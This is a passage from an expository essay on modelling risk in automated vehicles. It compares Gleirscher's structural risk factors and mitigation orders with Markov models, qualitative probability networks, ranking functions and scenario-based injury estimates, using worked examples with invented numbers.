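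Many combined states are impossible. In a 2019 talk, Gleirscher showed a map of five driving hazards, each either present or absent. The map contained all 32 combinations. One was a collision with no other hazard active, even though the other hazards included being on a collision course and being in a state where a collision is inevitable. The engineer has to specify which combinations can occur and in what order.

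### Constraints between factors

A constraint is a rule about what may change in a single step from one risk state to the next. Factors that an engineer has combined and restricted in this way form a risk structure. These are the three most basic rules:

- "f causes g" means that when f becomes active, g must be active after the same step. An airbag that goes off for no reason causes a loss of control.
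- "f requires g" means that f can be active after a step only if g was active before it. A collision requires a near-collision.
- "f prevents g" means that g cannot become active while f is active. In an electric car, for example, a dead battery prevents unintended acceleration.

Gleirscher gives formulas for "causes" and "requires" but describes "prevents" only in words.

"Causes" states a sufficient condition and "requires" a necessary one. If the engineer writes only that a spurious airbag release causes loss of control, the driver can still lose control for other reasons, such as ice. If the engineer writes only that loss of control requires a spurious airbag release, the airbag can go off without the driver losing control. "Requires" also has two versions for several factors, one that works like an AND gate and one that works like an OR gate, so engineers can translate a fault tree into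 a risk structure.

The definition of "causes" changed between the two papers in a way that affects which recoveries a model allows. The 2019 definition applied at every step that began or ended with the airbag factor active, so the driver could not regain control until that factor had ended. The 2021 definition applies only at the moment the airbag goes off, and only if the loss of control is not already in its mitigated phase. Engineers who used the older definition could remove realistic recoveries from their model without noticing.

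Constraints can also reveal that the response to one hazard creates another. Gleirscher and colleagues model a robot arm that grips workpieces. If water or oil makes the gripper slippery, the robot can grip harder, but too much pressure can damage the workpiece. Their model therefore includes high pressure as a separate risk factor, which is mitigated by limiting the pressure. Damage requires excessive pressure, a failure to hold the workpiece, or both. A team that rated each hazard separately could easily miss that the response to a slippery gripper makes excessive pressure more likely.

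Adding constraints to a model can only remove behaviour. The proof takes the events in a sequence one at a time. Each step in the constrained model must be a step of the original model that also satisfies the constraints, so the whole sequence was already possible in the original. The constrained model is therefore a refinement, meaning a more detailed model that shows only behaviour the original allowed. If a crash is unreachable in the original model, it stays unreachable however many constraints the engineer adds, and in whatever order.

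This guarantee covers dangers but not escapes from them. Constraints can remove events that end a near-collision, such as braking, as well as events that start one, so a vehicle may have an escape in the looser model but none in the constrained one. A mistaken constraint is more serious because it can remove a real danger from the model. In one of Gleirscher and colleagues' examples, with six factors of four phases each, the constraints leave engineers 24 of 4,096 states to consider. This makes the model much easier to use, but engineers can safely ignore the other 4,072 states only if none of them can happen.

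### A small structure for near-collisions and weak brakes

An illustrative structure with two of Gleirscher's hazards as factors, near-collision and degraded brakes, starts with nine states. A near-collision ends directly or not at all, so its mitigated phase never occurs, which leaves six states. Suppose also that a vehicle parked at the roadside cannot enter a near-collision. This "prevents" rule, which starts from a mitigated phase, leaves five states.

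The last rule is that degraded brakes prevent the mitigation of a near-collision. If only one factor changes at a time, the structure looks like this:

| Risk state | Active factors | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | none | near-collision; weak brakes |
| Near-collision | near-collision | normal driving; near-collision with weak brakes |
| Weak brakes | degraded brakes | parked; near-collision with weak brakes |
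| Near-collision with weak brakes | both | none |
| Parked at the roadside | none (brakes mitigated) | normal driving, after a repair; weak brakes, if it drives off |

The fourth row, a near-collision with weak brakes, is a dead end because the vehicle can neither escape by braking nor reach the roadside during a near-collision. If the engineer adds collision as a final factor that requires a near-collision, a crash can follow either near-collision state, and it is the only event that can follow the one with weak brakes. The model therefore shows that the design lacks a response to this state. The engineer could add an evasive steering manoeuvre. The engineer could also make the vehicle pull over as soon as its brakes weaken, but that wouldn't remove the dead end, because a near-collision might begin before the vehicle has stopped.

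The last rule is too strict, however, because degraded brakes still slow the vehicle and will sometimes end a near-collision. If the engineer drops the rule, the dead end disappears, but the structure then allows degraded brakes to end a near-collision just as working ones do. Gleirscher and colleagues deal with this by adding complete brake failure as another factor. Degradation can lead to complete failure, and only complete failure impedes the mitigation of a near-collision. This is more accurate, but each added factor multiplies the number of states, and the engineer still can't record that degraded brakes work nine times in ten.

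### Comparing states without numbers

A vehicle needs a ranking of risk states to choose between responses. Gleirscher defines three such rankings, which he calls mitigation orders. Under the strictest, the fully comparable order, one state is at least as good as another if every factor is in a phase at least as good. Near-collision with weak brakes is therefore worse than near-collision with sound brakes, because the near-collision factor is the same in both states and the brake factor is better in the second.

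The fully comparable order often cannot rank two states, because a single factor with unranked phases blocks the whole comparison. It does not even rank being parked at the roadside with broken brakes as safer than being in a near-collision with working brakes. The parked vehicle is safer on the near-collision factor, but the brake factor is mitigated in one state and inactive in the other, and the template does not rank those two phases.

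The partially comparable order ignores unranked pairs. Its formula looks complicated, but for the three-phase template it reduces to something very simple. Let σ and σ′ be two risk states, and take any one factor. There are nine possible combinations of its phase in σ and its phase in σ′:

- If the factor is active in σ, its phase in σ′ cannot be worse. This covers three combinations.
- If the factor is inactive or mitigated in both states, its phases are either equal or unranked, and neither counts against σ′. This covers four combinations.
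- If the factor is inactive or mitigated in σ and active in σ′, then σ′ is worse in this respect. These are the remaining two combinations, and the only ones that stop σ′ from being at least as good.

So σ′ is at least as good as σ exactly when every factor active in σ′ is also active in σ:

active(σ′) ⊆ active(σ).

Gleirscher proves that a better state's active factors are a subset of the worse state's. For the basic template the converse also holds, so the order contains no information beyond which factors are active. Two different states can tie. For example, a vehicle parked with broken brakes ranks equal to one driving normally, because neither has an active factor. Both papers call this a partial order, but strictly a partial order does not allow different items to tie.

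The simplicity is an advantage because two engineers who agree on which hazards are active will agree on the ranking without estimating anything. The drawback is that some pairs of states are left unranked. Almost everyone would say that a near-collision is worse than weak brakes on an empty road, but the order does not rank them because neither set of active factors contains the other.

### Ranking states by severity

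The strong mitigation order is supposed to fill these gaps by using the severity intervals. It merges the intervals of all the active factors into one, running from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. State σ′ is then at least as good as σ if neither end of its merged interval is higher than the corresponding end for σ, or if its merged interval lies inside the one for σ and is narrower. Gleirscher takes the second case to mean that the consequences of σ′ are less uncertain.

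A short calculation shows that these two conditions amount to less than they seem to. Let the merged interval for σ run from a to b and the one for σ′ from c to d. The first condition is c ≤ a and d ≤ b. The second is a ≤ c and d ≤ b, with at least one of the ends different. Both conditions include d ≤ b. Conversely, suppose that d ≤ b. Either c ≤ a, and the first condition holds, or c > a, and the second does. So σ′ is at least as good as σ exactly when

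d ≤ b.

The strong order ranks states by their worst case alone, so the lower ends never affect the ranking. A state with no active factor ranks best.

This conflicts with Gleirscher's claim that the order is linear on groups of states that share a merged interval, which would mean that no two different groups tie. A group with the interval from 1 to 5 and a group with the interval from 2 to 5 are different, but each is at least as good as the other, so they tie. The order can therefore compare any two states, but it allows ties. The further claim that there is always a single riskiest group also fails, because in a model with just two factors, with these two intervals, both groups are the riskiest.

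The 2021 article keeps the definition and repeats the claim of linearity. Yet one of its own examples contains such a tie. It concerns manual driving, and the order ranks the states by these upper ends:

| State | Upper end of merged interval |
|---|---|
| Collision | 20 |
| Near-collision | 18 |
| Near-collision, after a spurious airbag release and loss of control | 18 |
| Spurious airbag release and loss of control | 17 |
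| No active factor | none |

Gleirscher and colleagues note that the two near-collisions rank equal, although one has two more active factors. Their tool, Yap, breaks such ties by comparing the lower ends of the intervals, which are 5 for the simple near-collision and 2 for the other. They point out that the state with the smaller lower end has more hazards, even though a smaller lower end might seem better. To agree with the partially comparable order, Yap has to rank the state with the higher lower end as better, because removing an active factor can raise the lower end of the merged interval but never reduce it.

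Ranking by the worst case is a defensible cautious rule, especially for engineers who have no probabilities. It can give odd results, however. A hazard that usually does no harm but could do 6 units ranks as worse than one that always does between 5 and 5.9. The strong order also loses a distinction that the simpler orders make. Give near-collision its published interval of 5 to 18 and degraded brakes an invented one of 2 to 10. The three orders then compare the states of the small structure as follows:

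| Comparison | Fully comparable | Partially comparable | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision with weak brakes, against near-collision with sound brakes | worse | worse | tie |
| Near-collision, against weak brakes | unranked | unranked | worse |
| Near-collision, against parked | unranked | worse | worse |
| Parked, against normal driving | unranked | tie | tie |

The tie in the first row is the most troubling. Weak brakes make a near-collision more dangerous, but the strong order does not reflect this because the merged interval has the same upper end whether or not the brakes are weak. An engineer could avoid the problem by using the partially comparable order first and turning to severity only for states that it leaves unranked or tied. But mixing two rankings can produce cycles in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A.

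Both papers also warn that merging intervals does not add up separate harms. If a robot can break two objects, each with a severity of 3 to 4, the merged interval for breaking both is still 3 to 4. Gleirscher suggests adding a factor for the combined damage, with an interval of 6 to 8. The two original factors cause this new factor, which replaces them in the calculation. This works, provided someone identifies the combination. The 2021 article adds that the strong order can be used only if every factor's severity refers to one compound consequence on one scale. In the driving example, that consequence is the impact on the driver, so the ranking excludes harm to pedestrians.

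How to choose the intervals is also unsettled. In 2019 Gleirscher recommended that if one factor causes another, the first factor's interval should contain the second's. The 2021 article recommends the opposite, on the grounds that a cause should have at most the potential impact of its effect. In an example with the airbag and loss of control, seven of the twelve possible mitigation steps strictly reduce the risk under the newer advice, compared with five under the older advice.

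A complete ranking also has ethical consequences, because it determines what the vehicle does even when every available action harms someone. Gleirscher and colleagues compare this to utilitarian ethics, which would choose the least bad outcome, and they accept that the criteria are open to dispute. They would prefer the machine to make such dilemmas unlikely. The engineer can model the conditions that lead to a dilemma as risk factors, so that the vehicle slows down or keeps its distance before one arises.

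### What engineers can do with a risk structure

The most direct use is to list the dangers and the best states that the machine can still reach from its present state. The same search finds missing mitigations, like the dead end above. In the manual driving example, a swerve-and-brake manoeuvre covers only one of the five states. Normal driving needs no mitigation, and Gleirscher and colleagues deliberately treat the collision as final. But the two states with loss of control have no way out either, because in the model a driver who has lost control can neither regain it nor end a near-collision.

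A risk structure can also serve as a specification for the controller. For each hazard, the engineer specifies what detects it and which action responds to it. In the driving example, a near-collision begins when the nearest object on the vehicle's path is closer than the safe braking distance, and the vehicle must then swerve and brake. Another model covers the details of the manoeuvre. Engineers can check a proposed controller against the structure or use software to generate one from it.

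On the road, each risk factor can act as a monitor that updates its phase as sensors report events. This is straightforward if every event has one outcome. It is harder if, for example, the vehicle detects an obstacle within braking distance but with low confidence, since the near-collision factor might then be active or inactive. The monitor has to track both possible risk states until further measurements rule one out. Until then, the vehicle can work with the best and worst of the possible states.

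The evidence for these uses is proofs and small worked examples, and the proofs cover only the factors in the model. Gleirscher states that engineers cannot use a risk structure to reason about "absolute safety", and the 2021 article repeats that safety is always relative to a known set of factors. For example, if nobody has listed ice on the road as a hazard, the small structure above still shows that sound brakes can end every near-collision. Adding constraints cannot correct this, because constraints only remove behaviour. Engineers have to learn of the missing hazard from accident reports, tests or experience of driving in winter.

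## What each kind of model can and cannot say

A structural model can show that braking sometimes ends a near-collision, but not how often. A Markov chain adds that information. *Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) defines one as a set of states with a probability P(s, s′), for each pair of states, that s′ comes next when the system is in s. The probabilities of all the steps leaving a state add up to 1. Each probability depends only on the present state, so anything in the vehicle's past that affects the next step, such as brake wear, has to be part of the state. If an engineer erases the probabilities and keeps an arrow for every step whose probability was positive, the result is a structural model.

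### Two vehicles with the same diagram

Two invented vehicles, A and B, have the same three states and the same possible steps:

| Step | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving → normal driving | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Normal driving → near-collision | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Near-collision → normal driving | 0.999999 | 0.9 |
| Near-collision → collision | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Collision → collision | 1 | 1 |

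Each step from normal driving takes an hour. A near-collision lasts only seconds, which is short enough to leave out of the calculation. Both vehicles have 0.01 near-collisions per hour, but the probability that a near-collision becomes a collision is 0.000001 for vehicle A and 0.1 for vehicle B. Vehicle A therefore has 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour, or one in 100 million hours, and vehicle B has 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, or one in 1,000 hours. If they drove day and night, A would average about 11,400 years between collisions and B about six weeks.

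Both vehicles have the same structural model, with the same dangers and escapes, and the mitigation orders rank its states identically, so nobody could use it to choose between them. This is a severe limitation for a buyer or a regulator, because one vehicle is 100,000 times as dangerous as the other.

### What structure settles by itself

If the chain has finitely many states, the diagram shows whether the long-run probability of a collision is zero or one. It is zero if no path leads to a collision, and one if a collision remains reachable from every state the vehicle can enter before colliding. Vehicles A and B both meet the second condition, so each will eventually collide with probability one if it drives for ever.

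The proof needs only a lower bound on the chance of a collision. Let N be the number of states and β the smallest positive probability in the chain. From any state where a collision is reachable, the shortest path to it has fewer than N steps, and each step has a probability of at least β. The chance of a collision within the next N steps is therefore at least α = βᴺ. The chance of avoiding one for k such periods in a row is at most

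(1 − α)ᵏ,

which shrinks to zero as k grows. For vehicle B this gives α = 10⁻⁶ and for vehicle A only 10⁻¹⁸, but the argument works for any α above zero. An endless drive without a collision is still a possible path through the diagram. It just has probability zero.

Gleirscher and colleagues reason similarly about hazards that a machine cannot mitigate. They argue that a state with such a hazard exposes the machine to the residual risk "infinitely long and often", so the hazard's consequences almost certainly occur. This conclusion requires unlimited time and a chance of harm that does not fall toward zero.

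Real vehicles have limited lifetimes. Over 10,000 hours of driving, A has a 0.01% chance of colliding and B has a 99.995% chance. An engineer can add retirement to the diagram, but its structure then determines even less about the risk of collision. If the operator retires each vehicle with probability 0.0001 in any hour of normal driving, the probability that it ever collides is about 0.0001 for A and 0.91 for B. The diagram shows only that both values lie strictly between zero and one.

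With infinitely many states, knowing which steps are possible may not be enough to determine even what happens in the long run. For example, a vehicle that keeps learning might have a chance of colliding that falls every year but never reaches zero. If the chance in year k is 1/k, counting from year 2, the probability of no collision by the end of year n is 1/n. This falls to zero, so a collision is certain in the long run. If the chance is 1/k², the probability of no collision is (n + 1)/(2n), which never falls below one half. The possible steps are the same in both cases. Because the state has to include the year, there are infinitely many states and no smallest positive probability, so the proof fails. *Absorption in Time-Varying Markov Chains* (2020) describes the same effect in a system with just two states, where one step always remains possible but its probability falls to zero too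 quickly to make the step certain.

Some infinite chains still behave like finite ones. Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr call a chain "decisive" if, with probability 1, it reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. They prove that a chain is decisive if the chance of ever reaching the target from each state is either zero or above some fixed positive number, or if the chain returns with probability 1 to some finite set of states. *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness* (2026) extends these results by deriving bounds for chains in which long absences from such a finite set are very unlikely. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) notes that for finite chains, a computer can quickly find the exact probability of reaching a state with linear algebra, so the hard part for an engineer is getting the input probabilities.

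### Adding the vehicle's choices

A Markov chain cannot represent decisions. A Markov decision process adds them by giving each state a set of available actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. Suppose that in a near-collision with weak brakes, the vehicle can either brake, with a 0.3 probability of collision, or swerve, with a 0.05 probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and once the engineer fixes one, the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain. The engineer can look for the policy with the lowest probability of a collision, which in this example means swerving.

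In the structural model, either action can lead to normal driving or to a collision, so the model gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Gleirscher allows for a Markov decision process in his model of the machine's real behaviour, and the 2021 article lists adding decision processes to risk structures as future work.

### Nondeterminism and unknown probabilities

Gleirscher and colleagues treat three outcomes in a risk factor as nondeterministic: whether an event activates the hazard, whether a mitigation works, and whether a repair restores the inactive phase. They do so because engineers will often lack confidence in the probabilities, even if the machine keeps estimating them while it operates.

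They also distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a risk structure: imprecise analysis and imprecise measurement, which are epistemic, and physical variability, which is aleatory. In their classification, nondeterministic changes of phase can represent the first two but not the third. A Markov decision process would cover all three, which is a good reason to want one, but the intervals of severity already in the framework also cover all three.

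Treating two possible outcomes as equally likely adds a strong assumption. If each of 20 near-collisions independently had an even chance of ending in a collision, the probability that all 20 did so would be about one in a million. A nondeterministic model allows all 20 to end in collisions, or none, without giving a probability for either. It also allows outcomes to be linked. For example, two brake circuits with the same software mistake might always fail together, whereas if each independently had an even chance of failing, both would fail only a quarter of the time.

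A single probability that averages over engineers' uncertainty about a vehicle also loses information. Suppose that engineers consider a new vehicle equally likely to be like A or like B. Their probability that the next near-collision ends in a collision is the average of 0.000001 and 0.1, or about 0.05. This figure is reasonable for one near-collision, but if they treat it as the vehicle's fixed collision probability, they will calculate a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of avoiding a collision in 100 near-collisions. The correct figure on their own assumptions is about 50%, because a vehicle like A will almost certainly avoid a collision in all 100 and a vehicle like B almost certainly will not. After 100 near-collisions without a collision, they should also be nearly sure that the vehicle is like A, but they could not infer this from the single probability alone.

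The even split between A and B needs a justification too. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when the available information gives no reason to prefer one. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that this requires a real symmetry in the information, as with the two sides of a coin, and that knowing only that a number lies between 0 and 1 does not justify spreading probability evenly over that range. Suppose engineers know only that the collision probability lies between 0.000001 and 0.1. Two assumptions that both look neutral then give very different results. If the engineers treat all values as equally likely, there is about a 1% chance that the collision probability is below 0.001. If they treat all orders of magnitude as equally likely, the chance is 60%.

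Engineers can avoid this choice by keeping the range. An interval Markov decision process does this by giving each step a lower and an upper probability. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes it as a set of decision processes with the same diagram but different probabilities. With 0.01 near-collisions an hour and the range above, the collision rate lies between one in 100 million hours and one in 1,000 hours. This range is too wide to approve a vehicle, but it reflects what the engineers know. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) likewise keeps the toss of a coin with known probabilities separate from a choice with an unknown distribution, even when both occur in the same program.

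*Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) takes the opposite view, that nondeterminism is only ignorance of a probability, which one can write as a variable instead of a number. This works well for the unknown collision probability of a finished vehicle, but it is less convincing for a decision that the designers have not made yet. If a specification allows the vehicle to either brake or swerve, the designers are free to choose, and there may be no underlying probability to discover.

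### Raising and lowering the chance

Several languages fall between a bare diagram and a full set of numbers. *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (Michael Wellman, 1990) introduced one that records only the direction of each influence. A plus sign from "weak brakes" to "collision" means that a collision is at least as likely with weak brakes as with sound ones, whatever the other conditions are, and a minus sign means that it is at most as likely.

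Signs multiply along a chain of influences, so a factor that lowers the chance of a hazard also lowers the chance of the harm that follows from it. When two routes lead to the same outcome, their signs add. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because the net effect depends on which influence is stronger.

This is enough for some useful conclusions. By the earlier formula, repairing the brakes prevents nd(c′ − c) collisions per hour, so as long as weak brakes make a near-collision more dangerous, the repair helps whatever the values. This conclusion assumes that near-collisions are equally frequent with good and weak brakes. If the vehicle drives more slowly when its brakes are weak, it has fewer near-collisions, and the total effect of weak brakes is uncertain again.

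Emergency braking raises this problem directly. It lowers the chance of hitting something in front and raises the chance of being hit from behind, so its net effect on collisions is a question mark. The signs are the same in both of these invented situations, although the answers are different:

| Action | Frontal collision | Rear-end collision | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
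| Emergency braking, light traffic behind | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Emergency braking, lorry close behind | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The weakness is serious for safety engineering because safety measures often reduce one danger and increase another. Liu and Wellman's *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) gives the example of a flu shot, which lowers the chance of flu and raises the chance of pain. The ambiguity also spreads to everything that depends on the result. The paper proposes adding numbers step by step until the sign becomes clear, but shows that in the worst case this may be no easier than a full numerical calculation. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) instead looks for the information that would settle the conflict. In the braking example, an engineer would want to know how close the following vehicle is.

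Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, sensibly suggest that a representation should be no more specific than the reasoning requires. Signs are specific enough for deciding whether to repair the brakes, but not for deciding when to apply them.

### Orders of magnitude

Another language keeps the approximate size of a probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking functions, which give each possibility a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. At least one possibility has rank 0. *Action Networks* (2013) explains the connection with probability: choose a very small number ε, write the probability as a polynomial in ε, and keep only the largest term. A possibility with rank κ then has a probability of roughly

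Cεᵏ, with k = κ,

where C is an ordinary constant that the ranking leaves out.

The rank of "X or Y" is the smaller of the two ranks, and the rank of two independent events occurring together is the sum of their ranks. The ISO 26262 scheme combines its class numbers in much the same way.

Ranks improve on a plain list of minimal cut sets. In the brake system with a shared power supply, suppose each leak has rank 2 and a power failure has rank 5. If the leaks are independent, two leaks together have rank 4, so they are a more likely cause than a power failure. After the brakes have failed, the engineer subtracts 4 from both ranks, which leaves the two leaks at 0 and the power failure at 1. Two leaks are then the expected explanation, and a power failure is a mildly surprising alternative. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and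 causal modeling*, use ranks this way to represent how firmly beliefs are held and to withdraw them when new observations arrive.

The weakness of ranks is that small risks never add up. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 independent hazards, each with a probability of one in a million. With one rank for each factor of ten, each hazard has rank 6. The rank of "at least one of them occurs" is the smallest of 1,000 sixes, which is still 6. The true probability is

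1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

which corresponds to rank 3, so the ranking understates the danger by a factor of 1,000. The theory treats ε as infinitely small, and a thousand times an infinitely small quantity is still infinitely small. With a real ε of one tenth, it is not.

Wider ranks help if the number of hazards is small compared with the gap between neighbouring ranks. Ranks are therefore suitable for comparing a few explanations of a failure, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total risk of an automated vehicle, where much of the danger may come from a very large number of rare situations.

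### When a ranking of likelihood fits any probabilities

People may find it easier to judge which of two events is more likely than to estimate the probability of either. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) reports that such comparisons seem more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates. This makes them attractive for safety work, because experienced engineers disagree so much about probabilities. But a set of comparisons may not be consistent with any assignment of probabilities to the events.

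The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions that a sensible ranking of events should meet:

- Any two events are comparable, and if X is at least as likely as Y and Y at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- Removing the outcomes that two events share, or adding the same new outcomes to both, does not change which is more likely.

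Every ranking that comes from probabilities meets these conditions. De Finetti conjectured that every ranking that meets the conditions also comes from some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking over five outcomes. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that the conjecture holds for fewer than five.

A counterexample of this kind takes only a few lines. Let a, b, c, d and e be the five ways in which a vehicle's first collision could happen, and give them 10, 18, 31, 40 and 60 points. Rank every combination of them by its total points. Then make one change. The combination "a, c or d" has 81 points and "b or e" has 78, but rank "b or e" as more likely. No other combination has between 78 and 81 points, so every other comparison stays the same. The two combinations share no outcome and together include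 all five, so de Finetti's third condition does not link this comparison to any other. The ranking therefore still meets all his conditions. It contains these four judgements:

| Less likely | More likely | Points |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 40 and 41 |
| b or c | a or d | 49 and 50 |
| a or e | c or d | 70 and 71 |
| a, c or d | b or e | 81 and 78 |

If any probabilities fit the ranking, each entry in the first column would be smaller than the entry beside it in the second, so the first column would have the smaller sum. But each column includes a, c and d twice and b and e once, so the sums are equal and no probabilities can fit the ranking.

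The missing condition, which Dana Scott put into its standard form in 1964, rules out every contradiction of this type. It applies to two lists of events in which each outcome appears as often in one list as in the other. If every event in the first list except the last is at least as likely as its partner in the second, then the last event in the first list cannot be more likely than its partner. The lists can have any length, so this is an infinite family of conditions. Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axioms can replace it without a more powerful rule of proof. Engineers can still check a finite ranking by computer, by testing whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. If it has none, the check produces two lists like those in the table, which identify the judgements to reconsider.

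A consistent ranking usually allows a wide range of probabilities. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) points out that such a ranking corresponds to a whole class of probability measures. If an engineer says only that a near-collision is more likely to end safely than in a collision, vehicles A and B both fit. More comparisons narrow the range. For example, if the engineer considers a collision more likely than drawing one of three chosen coupons from Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, but less likely than drawing one of four, its probability lies between 0.003 and 0.004. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) proves that a ranking over a rich enough set of events, together with some conditions on preferences, determines a unique probability for each event. An engineer who provides a ranking that detailed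 is effectively giving numerical estimates.

Ibeling and colleagues question whether the use of numbers is the best place to divide qualitative from quantitative reasoning. They draw a line between languages that only add probabilities and languages that also multiply them. Plain comparisons between events need only addition. A statement that weak brakes make a collision more likely already involves multiplication, because it means that

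P(collision and weak brakes) > P(collision) × P(weak brakes).

A theory of risk that avoids numbers is not necessarily simpler. Statements that only compare probabilities can have exact numerical consequences. Suppose that rain and weak brakes together are as likely as not, and that weak brakes, given rain, are exactly as likely as rain. Then the probability of rain must be 1/√2, or about 0.71, although neither statement contains a number. When such statements involve multiplying probabilities, checking whether they are consistent also belongs to a class of problems that mathematicians believe to be harder.

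### Scenarios that nobody listed

If a structural model omits a hazard, such as ice on the road, adding probabilities will not put it in. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the listed steps out of each state add up to 1, so an unlisted step has probability zero. The chain for vehicle A therefore gives the same collision rate, one per 100 million hours, whether or not the road is icy.

Engineers can add a state called "other", as Kaplan and Garrick did with their list of scenarios. In a structural model, anything might follow from that state, so a collision becomes reachable from every state and engineers can no longer use the model to show that any state is safe. In a Markov chain, the new state needs a probability, so engineers have to estimate how often something nobody has described will happen. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest labelling the steps that a real machine takes but its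 model does not contain, so that gaps in the model can be found during operation. This can improve the model for the rest of the fleet, but only after one vehicle has encountered the missing condition, such as ice.

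## Why engineers want probabilities

Adding probabilities to a model does not reveal missing hazards, and it makes the model harder to build. Many engineers want them anyway, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the vehicle may drive on public roads. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some risk always remains.
2. Anyone who releases the machine accepts that risk.
3. To accept it rationally, they have to compare it with the benefits, the alternatives and other risks.
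4. Such a comparison needs a common scale.

Kaplan and Garrick argued at the start of their 1981 paper that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks, so rational decisions require a way to express risk quantitatively. Paté-Cornell (2025) makes a fuller case for the same conclusion in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

### Testing the argument

Some risk remains because designers cannot foresee every situation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that very cautious driving would reduce the danger, but also the mobility that people want from the vehicle.

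The company and the regulator accept the remaining risk when they release the vehicle, but much of it falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say. Keeping the vehicle off the road also imposes a risk on others, because people will then travel in cars with human drivers, who injure pedestrians too. This is a good reason to compare the two decisions, and to look at who bears the harm as well as how much there is.

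Paté-Cornell's account of rational comparison comes from John von Neumann's axioms about preferences, including that preferences must not be circular. A person who satisfies the axioms chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A regulator could reject this account and treat some requirements as absolute, such as stopping at red lights. But if several designs met them all, the regulator would still have to decide which were safe enough.

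The need for a common scale is the weakest step in the argument, because a repair with no drawbacks is an improvement whatever the probabilities are. Paté-Cornell accepts that qualitative judgement is fine where the right decision seems obvious, and often unavoidable in an emergency. Numbers become necessary when a measure reduces one danger and increases another, or when the budget cannot cover every repair. The common scale need not be a single number. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Paté-Cornell prefers the whole distribution of possible losses to the expected loss.

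She also objects that qualitative analysis generally ignores dependencies between events. One of her examples is the "perfect storm" off New England, in which three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have one after another. This is a fair criticism of verbal ratings, which are mostly what she means by qualitative analysis, but it is less fair to structural models. The fault tree for the two brake circuits, for example, showed that the circuits share a power supply, though not how much this raises the chance of losing both.

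The argument therefore shows only that engineers need probabilities for safety decisions that involve trade-offs. This is still a strong conclusion, because releasing an automated vehicle almost always involves them.

### Adding up the scenarios

To estimate the risk of a whole vehicle, engineers divide its driving into scenarios, such as a car cutting in, and add up the harm expected from each:

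harm per hour = sum over all scenarios of (frequency × crash probability × harm per crash).

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe this calculation for a vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads and conditions it is meant for. The following example has three scenarios and invented numbers:

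| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Chance of serious injury in a crash | Serious injuries per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 4 |
| A car cuts in | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 0.05 | 5 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Total | | | | 49 |

Hard braking ahead is 2,000 times as frequent as the pedestrian scenario and causes half of the crashes, but only 8% of the serious injuries. The pedestrian scenario causes 82%. Halving its crash probability would prevent 20 serious injuries per billion hours, more than twice as many as eliminating the other two scenarios.

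Engineers can use the same calculation to settle trade-offs that a structural model leaves open. Suppose that a more sensitive pedestrian detector would achieve this halving but would sometimes make the vehicle brake needlessly. If needless braking has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end crash, and such a crash has a 2% chance of causing a serious injury, the detector prevents more serious injuries than it causes as long as it brakes needlessly less than once in 10,000 hours.

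Some situations last too long to count as separate events. For a vehicle following a lorry, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the rate of dangerous errors during that time. If the vehicle spends a fifth of its driving time following lorries and brakes inadequately once in every 10 million hours of following them, the result is 20 dangerous errors per billion hours of driving. Engineers then multiply this rate by the probabilities of a crash and an injury, as before.

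The factors in the product can also depend on one another. Half of the pedestrian encounters might happen at low speed, with a crash probability of 0.00002 and an injury probability of 0.1, and half at high speed, with probabilities of 0.00018 and 0.7. The averages over all encounters are 0.0001 and 0.4, as in the table. Multiplying these averages gives 40 serious injuries per billion hours, but the correct figure is 64, because most of the crashes happen at high speed, where serious injury is more likely. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such a scenario into smaller ones, using cautious estimates, or building a more detailed model.

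### Setting limits and designing to them

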